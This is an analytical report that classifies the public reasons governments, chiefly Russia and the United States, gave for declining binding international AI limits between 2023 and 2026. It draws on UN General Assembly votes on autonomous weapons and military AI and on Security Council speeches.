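# Official reasons governments gave for declining binding international AI limits, 2023–2026

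## What governments were asked to accept and how their reasons can be counted

Between 2023 and 2026, the United Nations Secretary-General, some governments and several hundred scientists and public figures pressed states to accept international limits on artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposals dealt with weapons that choose their own targets, and others with the most capable AI systems in general or with giving the UN a central part in overseeing the technology. Several governments declined, most visibly the United States and Russia. They often said publicly that nobody had agreed on the terms, that rules would slow innovation, or that the decision belonged to sovereign states. The period ended without a binding worldwide agreement.

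### Binding and non-binding texts

A binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that creates legal obligations for the states that join it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened one for AI, the Framework Convention on AI, for signature in September 2024. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil-society campaign, lists it as the first binding international treaty on AI. The convention requires its parties to keep AI systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not regulate the technology itself.

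A resolution is a text that a UN body adopts, with or without a vote. Most resolutions are not legally binding. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law makes an exception for those that the Security Council adopts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. A summit declaration is a statement of shared intent that governments endorse at the end of a meeting, and it creates no legal duty.

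Most of the texts that governments declined in this period were resolutions or declarations. A non-binding resolution imposes no duties, so a government that votes against one is often objecting to where it may lead. In December 2023, for example, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons, and the resulting report urged a treaty by 2026 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). A state that foresaw this had grounds to resist even a request that looked harmless. Some stated reasons are therefore about the treaty a government expects to follow, rather than the text in front of it.

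### The main requests

The oldest request concerns autonomous weapon systems. UN News (2025) describes these as weapons that select targets and apply force without human instruction, and says that no internationally accepted definition exists. UN Secretary-General António Guterres first recommended that states conclude a binding instrument by 2026 in his July 2023 policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*. He repeated the call in October 2023 with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). According to Human Rights Watch (2023), they called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and restrict the rest. Guterres was still asking for the treaty "by next year" when he addressed the Security Council in September 2025.

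On 22 September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. More than 200 people signed at the launch, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, and the number later passed 300. The campaign gives examples, such as handing nuclear launch decisions to AI and building systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation, but it does not endorse a particular list. It does call for a treaty with clear prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent oversight body. Because the request came from private citizens, no government had to answer it, so a government's silence is little evidence of its position.

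Proposals for UN-centred governance are more diffuse. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits *Governing AI for Humanity*, published by a high-level advisory body that Guterres convened, with helping to bring about two institutions. The General Assembly established both in August 2025: a scientific panel of 40 members and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026. Neither can impose limits. Some governments wanted to go further. Panama asked the Security Council in September 2025 for an international regulatory framework, and China wanted the UN to play "a central role" and proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation.

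### The forums and how they decide

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly. According to the UN's *Action Phase*, a guide to the Assembly's procedure, most texts need a simple majority, but recommendations on peace and security need two thirds. Only yes and no votes count, so abstaining does not make adoption harder. The First Committee considers drafts on disarmament, and the Second Committee considers drafts on economic matters, before the full Assembly votes. If a delegation asks for a recorded vote, the minutes list how each state voted.

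A resolution in the 15-member Security Council needs nine votes in favour and none against from the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom). At the Council's open debate on AI in September 2025, governments gave speeches and could state a position without casting a vote.

A reluctant state has far more power in Geneva, where the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decides by consensus. The treaty has 128 member countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Its Group of Governmental Experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. The group's most recent mandate, reproduced in an official UN report (2025), was to formulate "by consensus" the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the experts could work on the contents of a text without settling whether it would bind anyone. The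 convention's review conference in November 2026 ended with an agreement to keep talking and no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The General Assembly also prefers consensus, which a single formal objection can break, but the majority can then turn to a vote. According to the UN guide, a delegation that holds out too long risks losing that vote and may also lose the concessions it had already won. That risk disappears where custom rules out voting. This probably shapes the reasons governments give, because a state on the losing side of an Assembly vote has some incentive to explain itself, while a state in Geneva can reject a word in the draft and wait.

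AI summits were held at Bletchley in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and Delhi in February 2026, and a parallel series on military AI began in The Hague in 2023. The host circulates a declaration, and each government that attends decides whether to sign. If one refuses, the others can still sign. Bilateral talks on AI are mainly between the United States and China. Either side can prevent an agreement, and neither has to publish what it said.

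### Counting the reasons

The unit of the count is one government's statement on one occasion. A government may give several reasons in one statement, and each counts once. If it repeats an objection a year later, the objection counts twice. The totals therefore measure how often governments used a reason, not how many governments hold it, and governments that make more statements have more weight.

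This report counts only the reasons that governments themselves gave in public for declining, whatever their private motives. A government declines when it votes against a text, abstains and explains why, refuses to sign, blocks consensus, or states its opposition to a proposed limit or to talks about one. General remarks about AI are not counted, even when they use the same vocabulary as the objections. The reasons fall into seven categories.

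| Reason | The objection | Something similar that does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Key terms lack an agreed meaning or are too vague to bind anyone | Noting the missing definition while asking for a treaty |
| Verification | Nobody could check whether other states comply | Asking for a treaty with inspections |
| Innovation | Limits would slow useful technology or economic growth | Praising the benefits of AI |
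| Sovereignty | An international body would take decisions that belong to the state | Worrying about foreign control of national data |
| Competition | Limits would cost the state its lead or its military advantage over rivals | Accusing other states of protecting their own lead |
| Forum | The matter is before the wrong body or under the wrong procedure | Preferring one body while wanting binding rules from it |
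| Existing law | Present law, above all the law of armed conflict, already suffices | Saying that present law applies to AI |

The right-hand column is easy to underrate. The UN's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a transcript of the September 2025 Council debate, contains an example of nearly every entry in that column, and a keyword search would wrongly count the following three as objections. Slovenia's president said that nobody could supervise AI systems without transparent algorithms, which sounds like a verification reason, but she was asking the Council to do more. Algeria put sovereignty first among its concerns and then asked for clear rules on military AI. France wanted the Geneva experts to continue beyond 2026 because it hoped they would produce a regulatory instrument.

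The existing-law category should likewise include only governments that say the law of armed conflict is sufficient for AI, since almost every government agrees that it applies. Guterres and Spoljaric dispute that it is sufficient. In their appeal, published by the ICRC, they argue that without a specific agreement, states can hold different views about how the general rules apply to autonomous weapons.

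Some categories are easy to confuse. When a government says that a treaty would hold back its AI companies, the reason is innovation if the loss it describes is one of useful products or growth, and competition if it fears losing ground to a rival. Sovereignty and forum reasons can also be hard to tell apart, but two speeches from the same Security Council debate illustrate the difference. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave a sovereignty reason when he rejected centralised control by "international bodies" in general and appealed to the independence of nations. Russia's representative gave a forum reason, objecting to the Security Council in particular as a body of 15 with too many Western members and asking colleagues not to read this as Russia's view of the UN as a whole.

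"Premature" is the hardest word in the record to classify. It can mean that states do not yet agree on terms, that the technology is still changing, that another body should finish first, or simply that the speaker would like to wait. The word alone therefore counts as none of the seven reasons. It counts as a definition reason only if the speaker ties it to missing or disputed terms, and as a forum reason only if the speaker ties it to the choice of body. Russia's representative said that the specialised bodies had yet to reach a common understanding of even basic matters, "including terminology", and concluded that "in this context" moving the discussion elsewhere was at the very least premature. Both reasons count under this rule. A stricter reader could fairly record only the forum reason, on the grounds that Russia was arguing about venue and mentioned terminology in passing. Definition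 totals depend partly on choices like this one.

### What each kind of record can show

An explanation of vote is the most direct evidence available. In this short statement, made before or after the vote, a delegation explains why it voted as it did on a particular text. The UN's *Procedural Roles of the Chairman* states that sponsors of a draft may not give one, so these statements come disproportionately from states with doubts. But no state has to explain its vote, and a no vote without an explanation records a refusal but not the reason for it. When the Assembly adopts a draft by consensus, the same kind of statement is called an explanation of position. In these cases the record probably understates opposition, because governments with considerable objections sometimes let a popular text pass.

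Speeches are harder to use because a minister at the Security Council is also addressing voters, allies and companies, and mixes reasons for declining with self-presentation. Kratsios spent much of his speech on the American AI Action Plan and a programme to export American technology. Only a few sentences gave reasons for rejecting international control, and they support two entries, sovereignty and innovation. His remark that AI will define "global competitiveness" does not count as a third entry, because he did not offer it as a reason to refuse anything.

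Sources also disagree about exact wording. The UN makes its transcript by automatic speech recognition and warns that it is not an official record. It contains errors, such as "Joshua Vencio" for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In the transcript, Kratsios rejects centralised control "in global governance of AI", but Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, quotes him as rejecting centralised control "and global governance of AI". In the first version he rejects one way of running global governance, and in the second he rejects global governance altogether. His reason can be counted as sovereignty under either wording, but how much he refused depends on which is correct.

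Governments can argue and qualify their positions in written submissions. The Secretary-General's 2024 report on autonomous weapons drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, so some represented several governments. These states chose to write, and they were answering a broad question about challenges and concerns. Even a detailed objection may not show how a government would vote on an actual draft.

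A government's refusal to sign a declaration is clear, but the government may not give a reason. If it gives none, it counts as having declined without a stated reason, even if a journalist has guessed at one.

In consensus negotiations, observers can often tell which words a delegation refused, sometimes to the hour, but the reasons stay private. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that Russia's head of delegation in Geneva reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The count excludes this remark because it was made in informal conversation, and it would fit none of the seven categories even if made publicly. Procedural disputes can also hide a government's position. Russia held up proceedings at the start of the same conference in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia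 stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), but such a dispute need not include any objection to limits on weapons.

Bilateral talks are the least documented. Each government publishes its own account, if it publishes one at all, and has a strong incentive to present the outcome as agreement. A proposal that one side rejected during the talks may appear in neither account.

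## Explanations of vote on military AI and autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly

The General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons every autumn from 2023 to 2026 and, starting in 2024, on military AI in general. The First Committee voted on each draft resolution, and the plenary voted on it again some weeks later. No more than six states opposed any of these drafts between 2023 and 2025, but by the end of 2025 the six included Russia and the United States.

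### Results and roll calls

The UN gives each draft an "L." number, and the numbering restarts every session, so L.56 was the autonomous weapons draft in 2023 and a text on nuclear command systems in 2025. The results below list votes in favour, against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year and draft | Committee | Plenary | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, L.56, autonomous weapons | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report collecting states' views |
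| 2024, L.77, autonomous weapons | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025, L.41, autonomous weapons | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Further exchanges, and completion of the Geneva experts' work |
| 2024, L.43, military AI | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2025, L.46, military AI | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 | Three days of informal exchanges in Geneva |
| 2025, L.56, AI in nuclear command | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | Human control over nuclear command systems |

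The 2024 and 2025 figures come from those years' editions of *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee*, published by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. For autumn 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour of a fourth resolution on autonomous weapons. The comparison for military AI stops at 2025.

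Published records of these votes are not always consistent. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives the committee result on L.46 as 166–5–5, three more votes in favour than Reaching Critical Will reports. The UN catalogue entry for the 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), confirms the plenary result of 164–6–7 but lists Russia and China among the additional sponsors, even though Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained. The note on sponsors refers to the record of a different meeting, so it probably belongs to another resolution.

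The states that voted no changed from year to year. In the 2023 plenary, they were Belarus, India, Mali and Russia, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). In 2024, they were Belarus, North Korea and Russia, according to the official roll call (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). India abstained that year, along with China, Iran, Israel, Türkiye and ten others, and the United States voted in favour.

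A year later, Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained, and India voted yes. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine had abstained in 2024 but did not this time. On L.46, the military AI draft, the no votes were the same, except that Belarus abstained.

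### Coding the American statement on L.46

The United States voted against L.46, and its *Explanation of vote* is a good test of the counting rules because it includes several kinds of objection in fewer than 200 words. The delegation began with the general position that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". This states what the government refuses but gives no reason, so it adds nothing to the count.

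The delegation said that L.46 risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology and the United States of America's warfighters". It called a UN attempt to settle how AI develops "a gross violation of national sovereignty" and added that this would "stifle innovation". This report counts each reason once per statement, so sovereignty gets one entry although the delegation raised it more than once. Innovation also gets one entry, although the delegation gave it only two words and did not explain how three days of informal talks could slow any technology. Counting this way gives a brief mention the same weight as a page of argument, which is a real weakness of the method.

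The delegation's reference to "warfighters" is harder to classify, but it is also a sovereignty reason, because the complaint was about who would control American forces. A government with that concern may also worry about losing to a rival, which would be a competition reason, but the delegation named no rival and no advantage at risk. Klare connects the vote to President Trump's talk of a "race" for dominance in AI. He may well be right about the motive, but the delegation did not offer it as a reason, so this report does not list competition among its reasons.

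The delegation also called the United States the "gold standard" for the use of AI and said that its military was the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons. This praise of American policy is not an existing-law reason, because the delegation did not claim that current international law is sufficient.

The final sentence of the statement is the hardest to classify. The delegation welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN" but said it could not support the resolution. This gets a forum entry because the delegation accepted the topic but rejected the UN as the forum. A stricter reader could leave this entry out because the delegation did not name an alternative body. With it, the statement has three entries, for sovereignty, innovation and forum. The delegation did not mention definitions or verification.

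Elsewhere in the same document, the United States joined the consensus on a cybersecurity resolution that supports a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, while insisting that its costs stay low. Washington evidently does not regard all UN talks on a critical technology as a violation of sovereignty. The Global Mechanism will work by consensus, as Cuba's delegate noted in the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025, automatic transcript), so the United States can block anything it dislikes there. This power to block explains only part of the difference in the US positions, because the informal exchanges in L.46 could not have imposed anything on the United States either.

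The United States was also resisting UN texts on many other subjects that autumn. It asked for a vote on the annual report of the Disarmament Commission, which passed by 172–1–1, and on a resolution about environmental norms in arms control, which passed by 178–1–2. The Assembly had adopted both without a vote in 2024. Therefore, some of the opposition to L.46 was probably opposition to UN texts in general.

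### The same government two years earlier

Under President Biden, the United States voted for the autonomous weapons resolutions in 2023 and 2024 and for the first military AI resolution in 2024. Explaining the US vote in November 2023, the delegate was "pleased to support" L.56 and thought the Secretary-General's report could help the expert group in Geneva, according to the official record, the United Nations' *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023).

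The same delegate said that "the time is not right to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument", and that the United States did not support "the creation of a parallel process" outside the CCW. A government that states opposition to talks on a limit counts as declining even if it votes yes, so the 2023 statement is included, with one entry for the objection to a forum outside the CCW.

The argument about timing gets no entry because it has the same problem as "premature." The United States and six allies had proposed draft articles to clarify how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, and the delegate said this work had to come before any responsible negotiation of a treaty. That resembles an existing-law reason, but the delegate did not claim that the law was already sufficient or that missing definitions were the obstacle.

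The US vote changed from yes to no in 2025, but the US position on a treaty changed less than the reasons given. Neither administration wanted to negotiate a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The Biden administration was willing to let the UN collect views and hold discussions as long as Geneva remained the central forum, whereas the Trump administration objected to the discussions themselves. In 2023 the delegate talked about experts, sequence and the right venue, and did not use the words "sovereignty" or "innovation" in the remarks on L.56.

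### Russia's objections from 2023 to 2025

Russia voted against all five drafts on autonomous weapons and military AI in these three years, and its explanations are the longest. In 2023 its delegate objected to the forum, saying that L.56 was "aimed at undermining the activities within the Group of Governmental Experts", which he called the "only and best forum" for the subject. He argued that the group includes all the key states researching such weapons and balances humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defence interests". He also argued that existing law was sufficient, saying that international law "fully applies" to these weapons and "does not need to be updated".

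Russia's representative said his country opposed "any international legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons, as well as any moratorium. No refusal in the record is clearer, but it has no entry in this report because he stated it without a reason.

He also said that autonomous weapons can be more efficient than human operators and reduce the likelihood of error. He used this point to argue that the draft dwelt too much on risks. He did not say that limits would hold back useful technology, so this is not clearly an innovation reason.

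In 2024, Russia added a reason based on definitions. In its explanation on L.77, Russia (2024) complained of "inconsistent use" of the terms "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems". It warned that this could create "legal uncertainty" and disrupt the Geneva group's efforts to agree on a description of the weapons. The objection has some substance, because leaving out "lethal" could extend the subject to systems that destroy equipment rather than kill people. But Russia gave it only two sentences in a long statement, most of which is about the danger of a "parallel discussion track" in New York. Russia also repeated its existing-law argument almost unchanged. The 2024 statement therefore has three entries, for forum, definition and existing law.

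The 2025 draft, L.41, partly tests how far objections to the forum explain states' votes, because its sponsors had moved some way towards critics who wanted the work to stay in Geneva. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the draft did not require another round of consultations in New York, but called on the parties to the CCW to complete the elements the Geneva group was already working on, "with a view to future negotiations". The campaign, a coalition that wants a treaty, was disappointed and called the text modest.

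Russia voted no again, although the new text should have reduced its opposition if venue had been its main concern. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), another automatic transcript, Russia's delegate objected to the words about future negotiations, which he called an attempt to prejudge the outcome and revise the group's mandate. He complained that the sponsors were pushing states to negotiate a binding instrument before they had agreed whether one was advisable.

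The test is imperfect because L.41 also put the subject on the next Assembly's agenda, and the delegate said that discussion there might put pressure on the Geneva group. Even so, the objection to a treaty seems to have mattered more than the objection to discussing the subject in New York. The statement still gets entries for forum and existing law because the delegate gave those reasons.

Russia used somewhat different arguments against L.46. Its delegate said that the draft promoted "an exclusively Western approach" based on the idea of responsible use, with criteria that "do not enjoy consensus support". His examples were the requirements that military AI be human-centred, reliable and trustworthy. This report classifies the argument under definitions because Russia disputed the key terms, although it objected to whose terms they were at least as much as to what they meant.

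The delegate also objected to the forum, saying that states could discuss military AI in the UN Disarmament Commission at no extra cost. He predicted that the new exchanges would repeat the New York consultations of May 2025, where a limited number of states had restated familiar positions. Stop Killer Robots says 96 states attended those consultations, about half the UN's members.

### Iran and Belarus on missing definitions

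Iran made definitions its first objection to autonomous weapons drafts in both 2023 and 2025. When it abstained on L.56 in 2023, its delegate said that the definition and scope of "lethal autonomous weapons" in the draft "are not clearly defined". He also opposed extending the Geneva group's reach beyond the parties to the CCW, which counts as a forum reason because it is an objection to procedure. When Iran abstained on L.41 in 2025, its delegate repeated the sentence about definitions almost word for word. The delegate added that moving from lethal autonomous weapons to autonomous weapons in general "gives rise to serious concerns", and described the Geneva group as the most appropriate forum. Each statement gets one entry for definition and one for forum.

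Belarus abstained on L.46 because the draft "doesn't provide clear definitions of key concepts". Its delegate also said the text failed to distinguish between areas of disarmament, such as conventional and chemical weapons, that need different rules. He wanted the discussion to stay with the Geneva group and the Disarmament Commission. Belarus is again counted under definition and forum. The delegate said Belarus had abstained in 2024 for the same reasons, but this is counted as one statement because he made it on one occasion.

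Talks are a normal way to agree on definitions, so it is not obvious why a draft that sets up talks should need agreed definitions first. A better version of the objection is that a process's title determines what states will discuss, and a state that accepts a broad title in New York may find it hard to argue for a narrow one in Geneva. Iran's complaint about dropping "lethal" fits this version. The Belarusian complaint fits it less well because the delegate did not say which concepts were missing.

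On L.46, Iran objected to the "ambiguous notion of responsible application", which its delegate said reflected "a selective and restrictive tendency". This counts as a definition reason. He also said it would be "premature" to claim that international law fully applies to AI, and asked for a comprehensive study first. The second objection gets no entry under the rule for "premature", because his reason was limited understanding of the technology's implications, not disputed terms or the choice of body.

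He also defended the right of all states to develop new technologies and said a few countries must not monopolise them. This report does not list that statement under sovereignty because his complaint was about other states, not decisions by an international body.

Neither Russia nor Iran supported L.46, but their views of existing law differed. Russia thought it was good enough for autonomous weapons, while Iran would not yet agree that it fully applied to military AI. A count of reasons can hide such disagreements between governments that resisted the same text.

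### Governments that shared the forum argument and voted yes

India voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024 and voted yes in 2025. In its explanation of the last vote, India (2025) acknowledged the sponsors' efforts "to accommodate our concerns" and said that it "continues to believe" the CCW is the appropriate forum. This suggests that venue was among its earlier concerns, but the statement explains a vote in favour of L.41, so it is not counted here as a reason for declining. Apparently the draft changed between 2024 and 2025 and India's opinion about where the talks belong did not.

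The United Kingdom spoke on L.41 for 15 governments, including Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and several states on NATO's eastern flank. They supported continued discussion but insisted that any future negotiations must take place within the CCW and "must not prejudge the nature of their outcome". Most of them were attaching a condition to their support, but Poland and Türkiye abstained in the plenary, so the joint statement also explains their abstentions. This report counts the statement as one forum entry for each of those two governments and none for the rest.

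The argument that the Geneva group is the right place came from governments that voted yes, abstained and voted no, so it cannot by itself explain a no vote. It may also be partly about power, since every state in Geneva can block a decision. In 2023, Russia's delegate listed "the principle of consensus" among the things the work there should preserve.

Russia, Iran and India also opposed references to human rights law, an objection that fits none of the seven categories. In its separate explanation on L.46, India (2025) said that it does not accept obligations from human rights law in armed conflict, and that the subject lies outside the First Committee's remit. India voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained on the two paragraphs concerned. In the plenary, each of these paragraphs drew 11 abstentions, while the whole text and the paragraph that set up the exchanges each drew five.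 Many of the governments with reservations about L.46 were therefore concerned about which law applies, not about holding more talks.

### Votes without a stated reason

North Korea and Burundi voted no on both L.41, on autonomous weapons, and L.46, on military AI, but Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation from either country. Burundi had voted for the autonomous weapons resolution a year earlier. Reaching Critical Will lists an explanation from Israel on L.41 but not on L.46. It lists one from Belarus for its abstention on L.46 but none for its no vote on L.41. On this evidence, all these unexplained votes count as declining without a stated reason.

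The lists have gaps. The 2024 list omits Russia from the governments that explained their votes on L.77, although Russia published its explanation in full. A government missing from the list therefore probably gave no reason, but it may have given one.

The entries from the statements discussed above are as follows.

| Government and draft | Vote | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, autonomous weapons, 2023 | Against | Forum, existing law |
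| Iran, autonomous weapons, 2023 | Abstained | Definition, forum |
| United States, autonomous weapons, 2023 | In favour | Forum |
| Russia, autonomous weapons, 2024 | Against | Definition, forum, existing law |
| Russia, autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Forum, existing law |
| Iran, autonomous weapons, 2025 | Abstained | Definition, forum |
| Poland, autonomous weapons, 2025 (joint statement) | Abstained | Forum |
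| Türkiye, autonomous weapons, 2025 (joint statement) | Abstained | Forum |
| Russia, military AI, 2025 | Against | Definition, forum |
| Belarus, military AI, 2025 | Abstained | Definition, forum |
| Iran, military AI, 2025 | Abstained | Definition |
| United States, military AI, 2025 | Against | Sovereignty, innovation, forum |

Eleven of the 12 statements in the table cite the forum as a reason, and six cite definitions. Iran made three of those six, and Russia and Belarus made the rest. None of the 12 cites verification or competition. The table omits some statements, including China's and Israel's explanations of their votes on autonomous weapons in 2024 and 2025 and a separate US explanation of its vote on L.41. It is therefore better evidence of which reasons governments gave than of how often they gave them.

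### Objections to starting a process

None of the resolutions on autonomous weapons or military AI in general would have imposed limits. In 2024 the Assembly created what Human Rights Watch (2024) calls a new forum for discussing autonomous weapons, and the other texts asked for reports or exchanges. The Dutch delegate, introducing L.46 for its sponsors, described a gradual approach and said, "We do not presume a fixed endpoint". The American delegation objected to what might follow, speaking of "starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to global governance.

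The fear had some basis for autonomous weapons. Consultations followed the Secretary-General's report, and by 2025 the resolution mentioned future negotiations. Russia had said from the beginning that the sponsors wanted to move the subject to the UN. But the 2025 resolution required less new discussion than the one before it, and the Singaporean broadcaster CNA (2026) reported that the Geneva conference of November 2026 still left open whether any future measures would be binding. The fear had less basis for military AI, because L.46 did not mention negotiating a treaty.

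The plenary's votes on individual paragraphs of the 2024 resolution also suggest that the process was the main point of dispute. The paragraph on consultations in New York passed by 134 votes to 3, with 21 abstentions. That was more abstentions than any other paragraph drew, and six more than the resolution as a whole.

The draft on nuclear command systems came closer to a limit, because in it the Assembly demanded that states maintain human control over these systems, including those that use AI. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and 44 states abstained. The nuclear subject, rather than the demand, could account for much of the added opposition, since nuclear resolutions usually divide the Assembly. One on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, for example, passed by 135–11–33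 in the same session.

None of the 12 statements gave verification as a reason, but this absence also needs careful interpretation. Two days before the committee voted on L.46, France, the United Kingdom and the United States explained why they opposed two resolutions on weapons in space. They said a proposed space treaty "fails to define what a weapon in outer space actually is" and lacks "robust and reliable verification mechanisms". The American delegate repeated both points in a national statement. The count excludes these objections because they are not about AI, but they show that the United States readily used definition and verification as reasons when it had a draft treaty to criticise.

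The military AI resolution contained no treaty text, and so no obligations to verify. A government that doubted whether AI limits could be verified had little reason to raise that doubt in a vote about three days of talks.

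## Speeches and votes on general AI governance at the United Nations

The General Assembly also dealt with AI outside its disarmament work, as a matter of development, scientific advice and the UN's own role. In March 2024, all 193 members accepted its first resolution on the subject, which the United States led. In November 2026, a Russian draft on some of the same themes passed the Second Committee by 79 votes to 57. By then, the American president had told the Assembly that he rejected international regulation of AI.

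### What governments accepted in 2024 and 2025

Wang (2026), in *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*, a China News Service dispatch reposted two years after the event, reports that the Assembly adopted the first resolution by consensus on 21 March, during its 78th session. Its subject was the use of safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. Sierra Leone's foreign minister described it to the Security Council in September 2025, according to the UN transcript. He said that 120 states had co-sponsored it. In his summary, states should design, test and deploy AI in line with the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and should not use it to undermine peace or repress human rights. (He dated the resolution to 2023, which the session number rules out.)

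These are serious principles, but a government gave up little by accepting them. The resolution was not binding, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether a particular system repressed anyone.

The resolution's wording did not stop Russia from joining the consensus either. The title includes the word "trustworthy", and Wang reports that the resolution also requires AI systems to be human-centred. In 2025 Russia opposed the resolution on military AI partly because those two criteria, applied to armed forces, did not have general support. Russia could reasonably want more precision about weapons than about development projects, but the contrast suggests that governments object to loose wording mainly when they dislike where a text may lead.

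Later in 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution from China on helping developing countries build AI capacity, also by consensus. Pakistan's defence minister called it the first multilaterally agreed blueprint of its kind.

Resolution 79/325 created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025. Panama's foreign minister credited Costa Rica and Spain with leading the negotiations. According to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, the panel's members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, serve for three years and publish an annual report on the opportunities and risks of AI. Neither body can impose limits, which is probably why China and Russia could both welcome them in the Security Council a month later.

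### The requests before the Security Council

South Korea held the Council's presidency in September 2025 and called an open debate on AI and international peace and security. The debate began on 24 September and was still under way on the 26th, according to the heading of the United Nations' *La inteligencia artificial y la paz y la seguridad internacionales* (2025). The Council had no draft before it. In the opening speeches, Guterres repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons and asked for "coherent global regulatory frameworks", with clear rules for military uses. Yoshua Bengio, whom the Council had invited to brief it, asked governments to support international red lines.

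Twenty-six governments spoke on the first day. Two of them, the United States and Russia, gave reasons for declining something, but they declined different things and saw the danger differently.

### Kratsios's case against international control

Michael Kratsios said that improper use of AI could erode deterrence, create instability and strengthen systems of political control. He said the administration would guard against this by holding national security uses to the standards of privacy, civil liberties and transparency in American law.

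He then said that "broad over regulation" encourages centralisation, stifles innovation, and increases the danger that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". The United States gave the innovation reason again when it later voted against the military AI resolution. The claim about tyranny is more unusual because it treats regulation as a source of danger, the reverse of the usual safety argument, and it fits none of the seven categories. Kratsios did not explain how regulation would increase this danger. He may have meant that heavy rules leave AI in the hands of the state and a few large companies. That is a reasonable worry about some licensing schemes, but it has little bearing on, for example, a ban on weapons that operate without human control.

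Kratsios's remark about "ideological fixations" has the same problem. He called social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" dangers to progress and obstacles to using the technology responsibly. This partly repeats the innovation reason, but by saying "so-called" he also disputed the premise of the request. Bengio had told the same meeting that researchers do not know how to make advanced AI reliably follow instructions, and that states should prepare for a loss of control even if the probability is small. Kratsios treated this concern as a political attitude and did not answer the argument.

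The classification has no category for refusing a treaty because the risk is imaginary, so the speech is entered only under sovereignty and innovation. Those two entries understate how far the United States was from the kind of agreement Bengio wanted, because a government that thinks a risk is imaginary would keep refusing even after others had settled how to define the risk and who would inspect.

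In the positive part of his speech, Kratsios argued for sovereignty. He said that the path to a flourishing future lay in the freedom of citizens, the prudence of statesmen and the independence of nations, and he offered to help allies build "their own sovereign AI ecosystems" with American technology. Several other speakers invoked sovereignty to ask for more governance. Yemen's vice president called AI an issue of sovereignty because foreign parties might control it, and Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Bengio cautioned states against ceding their sovereignty to companies. Countries that build the leading systems and countries that buy them evidently see different threats to sovereignty, and international rules may protect the buyers.

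### Russia's objection to the Council

Russia's representative took the danger more seriously than Kratsios did. He said that nobody fully understands the risks of AI, and that a race to outpace rivals without matching efforts on safety could, like the arms race, threaten humanity's future. But he objected to discussing AI in the Council, saying he found it hard to see how such a general subject fell within its mandate. He proposed that the new Global Mechanism on cybersecurity address AI-assisted attacks, and that the Geneva expert group and the Disarmament Commission address military uses.

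His complaint that Western states are overrepresented in the Council deserves some scepticism, because Russia can veto any AI measure a Western majority tries to impose on it. Such a majority can still hold debates, choose briefers and give its preferred terms some legitimacy, and Russia's remarks make more sense as resistance to that.

His other theme was the vocabulary. He said that the regulatory system being promoted "explicitly divides AI applications into good and bad", and that the same small group of countries would decide what counts as responsible use. He cited the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris as meetings whose documents do not reflect everyone's views, and complained that most developing countries had not been invited to Seoul.

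This passage strengthens the case for giving the speech a definition entry alongside the forum entry. The definition entry was debatable when it rested only on the mention of missing terminology, but here Russia disputed a key term at length. Still, Russia cared more about who wrote the definition than about how precise it was. A looser definition of responsible use might have met the objection if it came from a body that included all states, but even an exact one written in Seoul would not have. The speaker said Russia wanted "universal agreements" reached through equitable dialogue, with states in the leading role.

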